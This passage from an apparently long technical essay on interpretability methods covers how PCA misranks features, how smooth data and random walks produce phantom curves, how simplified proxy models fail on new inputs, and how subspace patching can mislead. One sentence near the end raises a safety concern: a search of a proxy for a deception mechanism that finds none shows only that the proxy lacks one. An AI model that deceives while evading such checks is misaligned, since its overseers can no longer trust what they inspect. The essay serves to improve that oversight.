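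Casper accepted the transformer solution as solved "with an asterisk" for the missing function, but thought there was little room to improve on the explanation of the network itself. The solution doesn't explain why the network's mistakes cluster along the curved boundaries from the first two steps, while the network handles the irregular stripes from the third step well. Goldstein's answer is that the network never learned to track $b$ precisely. To explore this idea, Goldstein added random noise to the hand-built transformer's embedding of $b$. This experiment can show what mistakes an imprecise $b$ would produce, but not that it caused the mistakes in Casper's network.

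Casper also argued that much of the optimism about mechanistic interpretability assumes that networks contain neat programs that can be read off, and this one apparently did not. If that is typical, even an excellent explanation of a network may reveal little about the subject it was trained on. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn saw no loss for the field, since they had wanted to know how the model worked. Goldstein questioned the contrast between running a program and interpolating, because a network could follow a coherent procedure for each value of $a$ and still interpolate the points where the label changes.

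## What a projection hides and what it invents

PCA ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them, which can differ from how much the network uses them. In Casper's classifier the two mostly matched, although a third component mattered for a few hundred inputs. Other networks rely heavily on directions that a two-dimensional plot leaves out. PCA can also produce a tidy curve from data that contains no such curve.

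### Variance and use

Suppose a layer produces the vectors $(10,1)$, $(10,-1)$, $(-10,1)$ and $(-10,-1)$ equally often, and the network outputs 1 if the second coordinate is positive and 0 otherwise. The variance is 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The first principal component therefore has 99 per cent of the variance, and plotting it gives two clusters, each with as many 1s as 0s. Setting this component to zero changes none of the outputs. Setting the other to zero removes 1 per cent of the variance, but the network then outputs 0 every time, which is wrong for half the vectors.

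Most cases are less extreme. If the next step in the network is a weighted sum $w \cdot x$, the variance of the result is

$$\mathrm{Var}(w \cdot x) = \sum_k (w \cdot e_k)^2 \lambda_k ,$$

where $e_k$ is the $k$th principal direction and $\lambda_k$ is the variance along it. PCA measures only $\lambda_k$. The other factor depends on the weights of the next layer. If those weights are 1 and 20 in the example, the two directions contribute 100 and 400, so the one with 1 per cent of the variance supplies 80 per cent of the variation in the result.

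### Easy and hard features

Training can produce this kind of imbalance even when the task requires two features equally. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small MLP to compute two features of its 32 binary inputs, with a separate output for each. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to compute both perfectly on inputs it had not seen in training.

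The researchers then used regression to measure how much variance each feature explained in the last layer before the outputs. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same experiments, reports that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent and the hard one only about 5 per cent. In a plot of the first two principal components, the points formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature was almost invisible. When the researchers kept only the leading components of one such network, two were enough for perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Training on more easy features pushed the hard one into even later components.

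The output weights can compensate for a tenfold gap in variance, because it is only about a threefold gap in distance. The researchers also found that they could reverse the network's answers about the hard feature, whose direction varied less, by adding a much smaller vector than the easy feature required.

They traced most of the gap to two causes, one of which is the order in which the network learns features. Features that a network learns earlier tend to take up more variance, and it usually learns easy ones first. When they trained the network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed.

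The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, each with different intermediate results. For example, it can compute the exclusive or of $X$ and $Y$ as "$X$ or $Y$, but not both", or as "$X$ without $Y$, or $Y$ without $X$". The intermediate results account for some of the variance, which a regression on the finished feature misses. To include it, Lampinen and colleagues gave the regression a separate label for every pattern of the relevant inputs (16 patterns for four binary inputs). This alone closed the gap in networks that had learned the hard feature first, but left a large gap in other networks.

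Rare features also explained less variance. The researchers compared features present in 10 per cent of the data with equally difficult ones present in half of it, and suggest that the common ones explain more because they get more updates during training. Part of the difference also follows from how variance is calculated. A binary feature that shifts the vectors by a distance $d$ in a share $p$ of inputs adds a variance of $p(1-p)d^2$, which is $0.25d^2$ when $p$ is 0.5 and $0.09d^2$ when $p$ is 0.1. PCA can therefore easily miss a signal that the network uses only occasionally, even if it is strong when it appears.

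Low variance does not always mean that a feature is difficult. With the Adam training algorithm and moderate dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, the hard feature had slightly more variance than the easy one. In some image classifiers, shape accounted for more variance than colour, although the classifiers learned colour faster.

Transformers showed similar biases, but the pattern varied between parts of the network. Lampinen and colleagues trained models with an encoder, which processes the whole input, and a decoder, which produces the answers one by one. The models learned from 128 datasets of letter sequences, each with eight yes-or-no features to report. Just before the decoder's output, simpler features and those reported earlier generally explained more variance. At the end of the encoder, no feature explained much variance, but those that involved more letters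 tended to explain more.

In another task, with nested brackets, the type of the first bracket explained the most variance in the decoder, while the maximum nesting depth explained the most in the encoder. The decoder results are not quite comparable with those from the MLP, because the researchers measured each feature at the position where the model reported it. But the effect of answer order still suggests that explained variance is an unreliable measure of a feature's importance, since a feature's place in a list has nothing to do with how important it is.

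### Encrypted computation

In the MLP, PCA could at least find the hard feature in a later component. *Representation biases* argues that a system could compute with features that no such analysis would find. Its example is homomorphic encryption, a way to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it first.

A toy version can add digits without revealing them. To add 3 and 4, we first add the random keys 8 and 5 to them and keep only the last digits, 1 and 9. The sum of these ends in 0. Subtracting the sum of the keys, 13, gives $-13$, and adding 20 gives the answer, 7. Anyone who sees only the encrypted digits learns nothing about the original ones, because random keys make every digit equally likely. Full schemes can do any algebraic calculation in this way, and every intermediate result remains encrypted.

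The argument shows what is possible but gives little evidence about what training produces. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) point out that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that practical constraints may also push trained networks towards simpler representations.

They think representational analysis can find features that matter, such as the easy feature in the MLP, which controls one of the outputs. But it may not give a complete account. They worry about a "streetlight effect", in which researchers concentrate on the signals that are easiest to detect. Ignoring variance would not help, because many directions are just noise. In the MLP, all but two dimensions must ultimately be irrelevant to the two outputs.

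Experiments that change the representation don't solve the problem on their own either, because researchers usually use PCA or regression to choose what to change. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of the system's behaviour and looking for what controls each part of it. In the MLP, this would quickly expose the omission, because changing the easy feature's direction doesn't affect the answers about the hard one.

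### A small third component in the delimiter check

The same difficulty arises when attention outputs lie almost entirely in the plane spanned by two delimiters' value vectors. We can't tell from the size of the remainder whether it is noise from leaked attention or a signal that later layers use.

In the earlier example, one token leaked 0.05 of its attention to a content token. As a result, its output was the only one with a nonzero third coordinate, 0.2, and the second component held only about 1 per cent of the centred variance. Yet a single neuron in the next MLP could compute $\max(0, z - 0.1)$ from the third coordinate $z$ and so respond only to the token that leaked attention. If the content token were a word like "not", the network might depend on this neuron.

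A researcher can test whether the network uses the remainder by resampling it, as Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did with the later components of Casper's classifier, and seeing whether the network's answers change. If they don't, the remainder is noise for those inputs. If they do, the hypothesis might still be right that at least 95 per cent of the attention goes to delimiters, but it leaves out something the network uses.

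Average accuracy is a poor way to judge the effect of removing the signal. If the signal matters for one input in 200, removing it can lower accuracy by at most half a percentage point. A better test is to check which answers change and whether the affected inputs have something in common.

### A path that never turns back

PCA can also produce shapes that seem to need an explanation but don't. This happens most easily when the vectors change gradually along a natural order, such as sequence position, layer or training step.

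Take four points, each one step from the last, with every step in a new direction:

| Point | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,0,0)$ | −0.85 | 0.35 |
| $(1,0,0)$ | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| $(1,1,0)$ | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| $(1,1,1)$ | 0.85 | 0.35 |

No coordinate decreases along the path, and each point is further from the start than the one before. But the second component falls, levels off and returns to its starting value, so a plot of the first two components is U-shaped. Someone looking at the plot might conclude that one quantity grows steadily along the path while another dips in the middle. The three components account for 68, 20 and 12 per cent of the variance.

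For $n$ points built in this way, the values of the $k$th component are proportional to

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k (t + \tfrac12)}{n}\right), \qquad t = 0, \dots, n-1 .$$

The first component is half a wave, the second a whole wave, the third one and a half waves, and so on. Plotting two of these waves against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that oscillates at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. The first two components give part of a parabola, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. The first and third give an S shape.

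Random walks behave in the same way if they have many more dimensions than steps, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived the share of variance in the $k$th component for a long walk:

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2} .$$

In a high-dimensional random walk, the first principal component explains about 61 per cent of the variance, the second 15 per cent and the third 7 per cent. The projections of a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also examined real training runs, including one of the image classifier ResNet-50, and found variances resembling those of a random walk with drift. A smooth curve in a plot of a training run is therefore weak evidence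 that the network passed through distinct phases.

These shares also make some measures of effective rank very low. The formula gives a long walk a participation ratio of exactly 2.5 and a stable rank of about 1.6, even though every step goes in a new direction.

Even an untrained attention head can produce such a path. The head in the earlier example attends evenly and has perpendicular value vectors of length 1, so its output at position $t$ is the average of the first $t$ value vectors. The step from this output to the next has length $1/\sqrt{t(t+1)}$ and is perpendicular to every other step. Because the steps shrink, the components are not exact cosines, but the first still moves in one direction along the sequence and the second still turns once. A researcher who coloured the plot by position might think that the head had learned to track position.

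Following the residual stream from layer to layer carries a similar risk, because each layer adds its output to what is already there. *the purposeful drunkard*, a LessWrong post, describes plots of this kind in which people saw one behaviour that develops with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers. The post's author had made a related mistake. The author and a colleague saw curves in a PCA plot of a sampling process, decided that the process must have a hidden bias, and only later thought to compare it with a random walk.

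### Why smooth data gives waves

The effect is not limited to random walks. PCA finds each component's values along the sequence from the matrix of dot products between positions, $K(s,t) = x_s \cdot x_t$, after centring. Suppose these dot products depend only on the distance between the positions, so that $K(s,t) = \kappa(s-t)$, and the positions form a ring, so that there are no ends. Multiplying $K$ by a wave of frequency $\omega$ that fits the ring then gives

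$$\sum_t \kappa(s-t)\, e^{i\omega t} = \hat\kappa(\omega)\, e^{i\omega s} ,$$

which is the same wave multiplied by a number, $\hat\kappa(\omega)$. Waves are therefore the eigenvectors of $K$, whatever the vectors represent. If the data is smooth, low frequencies have the largest eigenvalues, so they become the leading components. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, finds the same connection in physics, where the principal components of systems that look the same from every site of a lattice correspond to Fourier modes.

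Shinn warned neuroscientists about these waves in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). In a commentary, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording explain that the waves can come from smoothness in time or space, or from signals that are slightly shifted relative to each other.

Signals that are out of step can also raise the apparent number of dimensions. Suppose every coordinate of a vector follows the same signal $f$, but coordinate $i$ lags by a small amount $\delta_i$. Then

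$$x_i(t) = f(t - \delta_i) \approx f(t) - \delta_i f'(t) ,$$

so the vectors lie close to a plane instead of a line, even though there is only one signal. If $f$ rises and falls once, its slope $f'$ is first positive and then negative, and the second component looks like an oscillation.

Dyer and Kording stress that very different datasets can have similar principal components. They illustrate this with three sets of points that have the same components: a single cloud, several overlapping clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur. PCA gives two dimensions for the dinosaur, although the drawing is one continuous line.

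### A turning point during training

A suspicious curve can still be meaningful if other evidence supports it. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to predict the next value in sequences of noisy examples that followed a hidden linear rule. Each model's training rules came from a fixed list, which ranged from a single rule to 32,768 across models.

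A model can solve this task by memorising the list or by using ridge regression, a general method that also works for new rules. Carroll and colleagues saved copies of the models throughout training, recorded their predictions on the same inputs, and ran PCA on all the predictions together. In the plot of the first two components, models trained on short lists moved straight towards the memorised solution. Those trained on lists of intermediate length curved towards ridge regression and then turned away.

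The researchers warn that such turning points may not be meaningful, because random walks produce them too. They trust this one because the models' error on new rules, measured separately, fell and then rose, and was lowest at about the point where the second component turned. It is also hard to explain by smoothness alone how the path changed with the length of the list.

The exact curves are less reliable. The first two components explained only 27.5 per cent of the variance, and the plot looked fairly different with evenly spaced checkpoints than with more checkpoints from early in training.

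A commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* warns against dismissing every Lissajous curve. The commenter argues that if a system develops in stages, the first principal component tends to measure how far it has developed. The second component would then change direction near the midpoint of that development, which may be far from the midpoint in time. The commenter had noticed this in several systems but had only partly proved it.

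### A helix in nuclear data

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, had to consider whether their main finding was an artifact of PCA. They trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. Each number had its own embedding, and the embeddings formed a helix when projected onto the first three principal components.

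Their first argument is that the network needs the leading components. They recovered most of the network's accuracy after keeping fairly few components and setting the rest to zero. This shows that the components matter, but it doesn't show that their shape matters. Waves summarise any smooth data efficiently, so keeping the leading ones could preserve most of the accuracy even if the helix were an artefact.

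The shape itself provides a better argument. In phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. But Kitouni and colleagues found that the first two components for proton numbers separate even from odd. That split reverses at every step, the highest possible frequency, so smoothness would put it in the last component. The split also has a physical reason, since the standard formula for binding energy includes a term for the pairing of particles.

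Kitouni and colleagues also fitted a helix to the points and changed its dimensions. Stretching it shifted the predictions by a constant, and widening it sharpened the downward arcs in the predicted energy. They compared these effects to two terms in the standard formula. This links the shape to the network's predictions, although they fitted the helix to the part of the plot that looked most like a helix.

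### Checking a curve

The most direct check is to run the same PCA on random data that is equally smooth. For a path through layers or training steps, a researcher can replace each move along the path with a random vector of the same length, then add the vectors in sequence to make a random path. Repeating this many times gives a null model for the share of variance in each component and for the number and position of turning points. If the random paths usually have the same U shape, the shape needs no further explanation.

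For vectors that vary smoothly without drifting, such as position embeddings, the random data should match the original's average correlation between positions at each distance, but not the exact dot product between every pair of positions. PCA depends only on those dot products, so random data that matched them all would give the same plot as the original, even if the original curve were real.

Shuffling the data is another common check. Each column has to be shuffled separately to break the correlations between coordinates. Shuffling whole rows leaves every component unchanged, because PCA ignores row order. Another comment on *the purposeful drunkard* suggests a test of this type, which compares the eigenvalues with those from shuffled data. However, a random walk would pass easily, because it has 61 per cent of its variance in one component, while the shuffled version spreads its variance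 over many. The test can reject the hypothesis that the data has no structure, but it cannot distinguish a meaningful curve from one caused by smoothness.

With a transformer, a researcher can shuffle the input instead. For a first-layer head, this means reordering the content tokens, leaving the delimiters in place, and rerunning the network. If the curve still follows position, it probably comes from position embeddings or averaging over earlier tokens. If each token keeps its place in the plot wherever it appears in the sequence, the curve reflects the tokens themselves.

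Repeating the PCA on part of the sequence also helps distinguish a real turning point from an artifact. In a walk with equal steps, the second component turns halfway along whatever stretch the researcher includes. With 1,000 steps it turns near step 500, and with only the first 600 it turns near step 300. A turning point caused by a real event at step 500 should stay at step 500 in both analyses.

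## Projections that fit the training data and fail on new inputs

Researchers compute principal components from vectors recorded on particular inputs. A direction that hardly varies on those inputs ends up among the last components, or in none of them, even if the network uses it on other inputs. A projection onto the top components can therefore reproduce the network's behaviour almost perfectly on the sample but badly on new inputs.

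In *OjaKV*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the components depend on the sample. They wanted to save memory by compressing the keys and values that a language model stores for earlier tokens. When they fitted a subspace to Wikipedia text, 3.5 per cent of the energy (total squared length) of the Wikipedia vectors lay outside it, compared with 25.5 per cent for news articles. Updating the subspace on a short stretch of the news data reduced the news figure to 9.7 per cent.

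### Testing a simplified network

Explaining an attention head by its first few components describes a proxy model, a simplified copy of the network that keeps only those components. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) simplifies several heads in the language model Chinchilla this way, using three components that captured 65 to 80 per cent of the variance in the heads' keys and queries. Transplanting the simplified attention from one prompt to another had the same effect as transplanting the full attention. The components came from 1,024 multiple-choice prompts, and three might not be enough for other kinds of prompts.

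In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested simplified proxies on inputs that differed from the training data in controlled ways. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer and a 32-dimensional residual stream. The training data was 200,000 sequences of correctly nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to 10 deep. The models had to predict closing brackets and were scored only on those at least 10 positions after their opening bracket.

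These models learned the obvious mechanism, unlike most of the models that Wen and colleagues trained on similar languages. The first layer attends broadly and computes the nesting depth at each position. The second layer uses the depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

There were four test sets of 20,000 sequences each:

| Test set | What differs from training | Original model's accuracy |
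|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | Bracket types, but not the order of opening and closing brackets | Perfect |
| Unseen structures, up to 32 tokens | The order of opening and closing brackets | Near perfect |
| Unseen structures, over 32 tokens | The same, in longer sequences | Near perfect |
| Unseen depth | Deeper nesting, up to 20 | About 75% |

Friedman and colleagues built the proxies by computing the SVD of the second layer's keys and queries on 1,000 training sequences. They then projected every key and query onto the first $k$ singular directions before the head calculated its attention weights, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

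They measured agreement with the original in two ways. One was the share of cases in which both models made the same prediction. The other was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their attention weights. For weights $p$ and $q$ with average $m = (p+q)/2$, this is

$$\tfrac12 \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{m_j} + \tfrac12 \sum_j q_j \ln\frac{q_j}{m_j} ,$$

which is 0 if the weights are identical and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, if they don't overlap at all.

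With only four of the 32 dimensions, the proxy matched the original's predictions nearly 100 per cent of the time on structures seen in training. On unseen structures its predictions deviated considerably from the original's, although the original still got almost everything right. Agreement was also lower on unseen depths. Replacing each key and query with the nearest of a few cluster centres gave the same pattern.

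The seen structures are an unusually easy test. None of those sequences is longer than 30 tokens, because long structures rarely occur twice, and even 28 brackets can be arranged in about 2.7 million ways. Friedman and colleagues also drew new sequences from the training distribution without requiring a familiar structure, and the results were nearly identical to those for long unseen structures. So the four-dimensional proxy also fails on ordinary new sequences. A random held-out sample would have revealed this failure, at least for new structures.

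### What the projection left out

The errors suggest that the missing dimensions helped the head distinguish between depths that are both odd or both even. In the second layer's keys and queries, the third component separates odd depths from even ones, which helps because a closing bracket and its partner always have an even number of tokens between them. But the head must also tell depth 4 from depth 6, and the proxies did this less precisely. On short sequences with unseen structures, they tended to attend to a position that was too early, at an even distance from the right one.

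On the deeper sequences, Friedman and colleagues compared the original model with an eight-dimensional proxy. Up to depth 10, the two made similar mistakes, often attending to a bracket two levels too high or too low. At depths 11 and 12, the original model often succeeded where the proxy failed. The model may use extra directions for deeper nesting, which an SVD of shallower sequences would drop. This explanation is tentative because Friedman and colleagues had no precise prediction of the depths at which the proxy would fail.

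A different simplification led to the opposite error. The original head gives almost all its attention to one bracket, so the researchers tried giving all of it to the highest-scoring token. This one-hot version is not fitted to data. It matched the original on every test set except unseen depth, where it was slightly more accurate. Its advantage was greatest at high depths and in cases where the original's highest attention weight was on the correct bracket. In the latter cases, the original still gave too much attention to other brackets.

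Someone relying on the SVD proxy would have underestimated how well the network performs on new inputs, and someone relying on the one-hot proxy would have overestimated it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* applies the same concern to safety. If researchers search a proxy for a deception mechanism and find none, they have learned only that the proxy doesn't appear to contain one.

### Code and commands

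Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java functions, then simplified one head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the original more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, even when the researchers counted only characters that the original predicted correctly. Deeper nesting in Java had no discernible effect on agreement. The researchers suggest that in code written by people, other clues in the context also help to predict the bracket.

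The gap between languages was larger for closing brackets and for names repeated from earlier in the function than for spaces and keywords. One head, apparently an induction head, mattered far more than the others for repeated names. With 16 of its 64 dimensions, agreement on repeated names was 75 per cent for Java and as low as 61 per cent for other languages.

A third task was turning commands such as "turn thrice" into actions. The proxies showed a small but consistent gap on sequences longer than those in training, but none when a familiar verb, "jump", appeared in new combinations. Earlier work had found that models that handle such combinations well store "jump" close to the other verbs, so a projection fitted to those verbs would probably suit "jump" too.

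The gaps have two possible causes. If the sample lacked the relevant inputs, adding them before computing the SVD should help. But if the network represents a feature weakly, as in the networks Lampinen and colleagues studied, a larger sample might not help, because the feature could still fall outside the first few components.

### Evidence from larger models

Work on compressing language models gives mixed evidence on whether PCA projections depend on the text used to fit them. In *Loki*, Singhania, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran PCA on the keys of 11 models using three collections of English text. The number of components needed for 90 per cent of the variance in a given layer was about the same for all three, and the compressed models performed about equally well. *VarRate* (2026) similarly reports that benchmark scores varied by at most 1.8 points when the components came from three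 different samples, one of them from different tasks.

Other studies found substantial losses. *SAKI-RoPE* (2026) describes a method that projects the keys onto a low-dimensional subspace to find the tokens that should receive attention. Recall, the share of those tokens it found, fell by 0.05 to 0.07 when the researchers fitted the subspace to literature and tested it on non-fiction, or the reverse. Recall fell by 0.08 to 0.17 when they switched between prose and code.

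These results conflict less than they appear to. Two datasets can need the same number of components without needing the same ones, and comparing three collections of English text is only a mild test of generalization. The compression methods also keep far more dimensions than an interpretability plot shows. Singhania and colleagues typically kept a quarter or half of them, and used the shortened keys only to select tokens before computing attention with the full keys. Because this selection needs only a rough ranking, it can tolerate many errors in the subspace that would undermine a claim that outputs stay within two dimensions.

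Sequence length may be a bigger problem than subject matter. In *Joint Subspace Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Decoding*, Song, Kim and Kim (2026) chose a subspace to preserve the scores between queries and keys. It worked about equally well whichever collection of text they fitted it to, but subspaces fitted to inputs of 32,000 tokens did worse at 128,000. Singhania and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B, fitting the components to keys after rotary embeddings, which encode position, raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from about 5 to over 10. Fitting them before the rotation avoided this jump. They suggest that the components fitted after the rotation had picked up positions specific to the sample.

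The problem also affects circuits, the sets of components and connections that researchers identify as responsible for a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) compares circuits found on different versions of the same task. Each circuit worked on the other's version in only 43 of 136 pairs. One circuit, for recalling which object is in which box, recovered 93 per cent of the model's behaviour for questions about the first object listed, but 27 per cent for questions about the eighth.

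Subspaces chosen for their effect on the output may carry over better to new inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used such subspaces to predict whether a model's answers would be right after changes such as rephrased prompts or added typing errors. Their best method beat the alternatives in 8 of 10 tests. Predicting correctness is different from reproducing the model's output, because a subspace that stops working on a new input can still indicate that the answer is likely to be wrong.

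### A head that stops attending to delimiters

The following invented example shows how the delimiter check can go wrong in this way. A first-layer head has no causal mask or positional encoding. The value vectors of BOS and the separator are $(2,0,0)$ and $(0,2,0)$, as before, and every other token has the value vector $(0,0,4)$. Three tokens have exponentiated attention scores of 30, 150 and 270 for BOS, 270, 150 and 30 for the separator, and 1 for any non-delimiter. If the sequence contains $m$ non-delimiters, each of the three tokens leaks

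$$\varepsilon = \frac{m}{300+m} .$$

Every training sequence contains only these three tokens and the two delimiters, so the leak is 1 per cent. The three outputs have rank two and centred dimension one, as the hypothesis predicts. The plane fitted to them is 1.6 degrees from the plane of the delimiters' value vectors. The table shows how the middle token's output changes in longer sequences, and what remains of it after projection onto the training plane.

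| Non-delimiters | Leak | Output | Output after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | $(0.99, 0.99, 0.04)$ | $(0.99, 0.99, 0.04)$ |
| 300 | 50% | $(0.50, 0.50, 2.00)$ | $(0.54, 0.54, 0.02)$ |
| 900 | 75% | $(0.25, 0.25, 3.00)$ | $(0.31, 0.31, 0.01)$ |

When the sequence has 900 non-delimiters, the head attends mostly to them, but the projected output still looks like an even mixture of the two delimiters. If a neuron in the next MLP computes $\max(0, z-1)$ from the third coordinate $z$, it switches on once the sequence has more than 100 non-delimiters, but it never switches on in the proxy.

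Comparing the planes would reveal the change, because with 900 non-delimiters the fitted plane is 83 degrees from that of the delimiters. Pooling short and long sequences also reveals it, because the rank rises to three and the centred dimension to two. Counting dimensions again on sequences of one length would not reveal it, because all three tokens leak the same amount.

### Deriving the limit from the weights

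In this example, the problem can be found from the weights, without running long sequences. The weights determine the attention scores, and the formula for $\varepsilon$ follows from those scores. If the hypothesis allows a leak of 1 per cent, it holds for three non-delimiters and fails for four. The weights also determine the delimiters' value vectors, so the plane these vectors span doesn't depend on a sample.

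In later layers, attention scores depend on the whole input, and an exact formula is rarely available. A bound may still be. Veličković and colleagues prove that the gap $\delta$ between a token's highest and lowest attention scores satisfies

$$\delta \le 2\,\sigma_Q\,\sigma_K\,\lVert x_i\rVert\,\max_j \lVert x_j\rVert ,$$

where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_K$ are the largest singular values of the query and key matrices. Layer normalisation just before the head limits the lengths of the vectors, so the weights alone can supply the bound. If it gives a gap of at most 10, the formula for the minimum leak shows that two delimiters must lose over 1 per cent of the attention once there are about 450 other tokens. This can refute the hypothesis for long inputs, but it can't confirm it for short ones, because a large gap could equally favour a content token.

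In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) used the weights of an entire small transformer to rewrite it as an equivalent program, then removed the parts that made little difference. They trained models on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and compared models and programs on inputs of up to 150. They counted a program as a success if it matched all the model's predictions on at least 90 per cent of inputs. Where models could handle longer inputs, the method worked for all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of 14 formal languages. It failed wherever models could not handle longer inputs.

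One program, for a single type of bracket nested up to four deep, determines what can come next by comparing the proportions of BOS, opening brackets and closing brackets. Unlike a fitted plane, a program like this makes a prediction for every length. But the researchers also used inputs of up to 150 tokens when simplifying the programs, so their results don't show that a program simplified on short inputs would remain accurate on long ones.

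### Choosing inputs that could break the claim

When the weights alone can't confirm or rule out the hypothesis, the sample should include inputs on which it is most likely to fail. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, recommends changing the data so that the supposed mechanism should still work but competing shortcuts should fail. For the delimiter check, this could mean working out the expected dimension for each change before adding content tokens, moving the separator or changing the number of separators.

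The added tokens should have high attention scores and value vectors far from the line through $v_1$ and $v_2$. Lengthening a sequence with tokens whose contribution the value matrix removes would be a weak test. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) describes this case.

Researchers should examine the new inputs separately before pooling them with the old ones. Rai and colleagues found that one circuit fitted to a mixture of two tasks could work well on both, even though the tasks used different mechanisms. When they mixed addition with the box task, the circuit recovered 92 per cent of the model's behaviour on addition and 70 per cent on the box task. Fitting one subspace to short and long sequences could hide a change in the same way. In the invented example, a three-dimensional subspace would reproduce every output at every length, even though the head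 attends to delimiters in short sequences and mostly to content in long ones.

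## What interventions on a subspace add, and how they can mislead

If a plane still fits a head's outputs on new inputs, that is only correlational evidence, because later layers may not depend on where those outputs lie. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the strictest definition of "mechanistic" interpretability requires causal methods, which excludes work that only describes the structure of a network's vectors or correlates them with inputs.

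A researcher can get causal evidence by changing a vector and seeing how the answer changes. Activation patching replaces a vector from input $B$ with the corresponding vector from input $A$. Subspace patching replaces only the vector's component in a chosen subspace. The resampling tests on Casper's classifier mostly used subspace patching on components that should not matter. Here the replaced component should matter, and the researcher has to use the hypothesis to predict how the answer will change.

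### Three interventions for the delimiter hypothesis

Suppose again that a group of tokens attends only to two delimiters, so that each output is $v_2 + a_i(v_1 - v_2)$. The following three tests are proposals, not published experiments. Each edits the head's output before the model adds it to the residual stream, then lets the later layers run as usual.

The researcher can remove everything outside the predicted plane by replacing each output with the nearest point in the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$. Like resampling the remainder, this shows whether later layers use something that the hypothesis leaves out. If the network's answers stay the same, the plane may be unimportant too, since the answers would also stay the same if the network ignored the head entirely.

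**Swap the coordinate between two inputs.** Token $i$ gets the attention split of token $j$ from another input:

$$o_i' = o_i + (a_j - a_i)(v_1 - v_2) .$$

In the bracket-counting model, with the equal attention scores assumed earlier, 1-tokens in the second and third regions have splits of 0.667 and 0.600. Changing the split of one token in the second region to 0.600 should lower the reported count for that region by one and raise the third region's count by the same amount. If nothing changes, later layers probably don't use the coordinate, although another head could be supplying the same information. If the second count falls but the third doesn't rise, the coordinate affects the counts but isn't simply a region label.

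A researcher can move a point along $v_1 - v_2$, setting its coordinate to a series of values $t$ between 0 and 1, and compare the network's output with a predicted curve. If the next step is a weighted sum with weights $w$, moving the coordinate from $a_i$ to $t$ should change the output by $(t - a_i)\, w \cdot (v_1 - v_2)$. With $w = (1,0,0)$ and the usual value vectors, moving from 0.1 to 0.5 should raise it by 0.8. If the next step is a threshold, the output should jump at a particular $t$. A match along the whole curve is better evidence than one successful swap, because it also tests the size of the effect. A flat curve means that changing the coordinate alone has no effect. A jump in the wrong place means that later layers use the coordinate, but not in the way hypothesized. Moving the point equally far in random directions shows whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect.

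### A patch that creates its own pathway

Patching a subspace can change the answer exactly as predicted even if the network doesn't normally use that subspace for the task, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023).

Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first differs between inputs, but nothing later in the network depends on it, so it is causally disconnected. The second is always 0, but the network's output equals its value, so it is dormant, meaning it would have an effect if it changed. Input $A$ gives $(1,0)$ and input $B$ gives $(-1,0)$, and the output is 0 for both.

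Now patch from $A$ into $B$ along the diagonal direction $d = (1,1)/\sqrt2$:

1. The two inputs' coordinates along $d$ are $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$, which differ by $\sqrt2$. All of this difference comes from the disconnected coordinate.
2. The patch adds $\sqrt2\, d = (1,1)$ to $B$'s vector.
3. The result is $(0,1)$, so the output changes from 0 to 1.

Patching the first coordinate alone has no effect because nothing reads it, and patching the second alone has no effect because it is the same for both inputs. Replacing the whole vector also leaves the output at 0. Patching along the diagonal changes the output because it writes part of the difference in the first coordinate into the second. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture of the two directions has the largest effect. PCA would not have picked the diagonal, since all the variance is along the first coordinate, but a search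 for directions that change the output would have.

The researchers found this effect in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 output information about whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this information. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute little.

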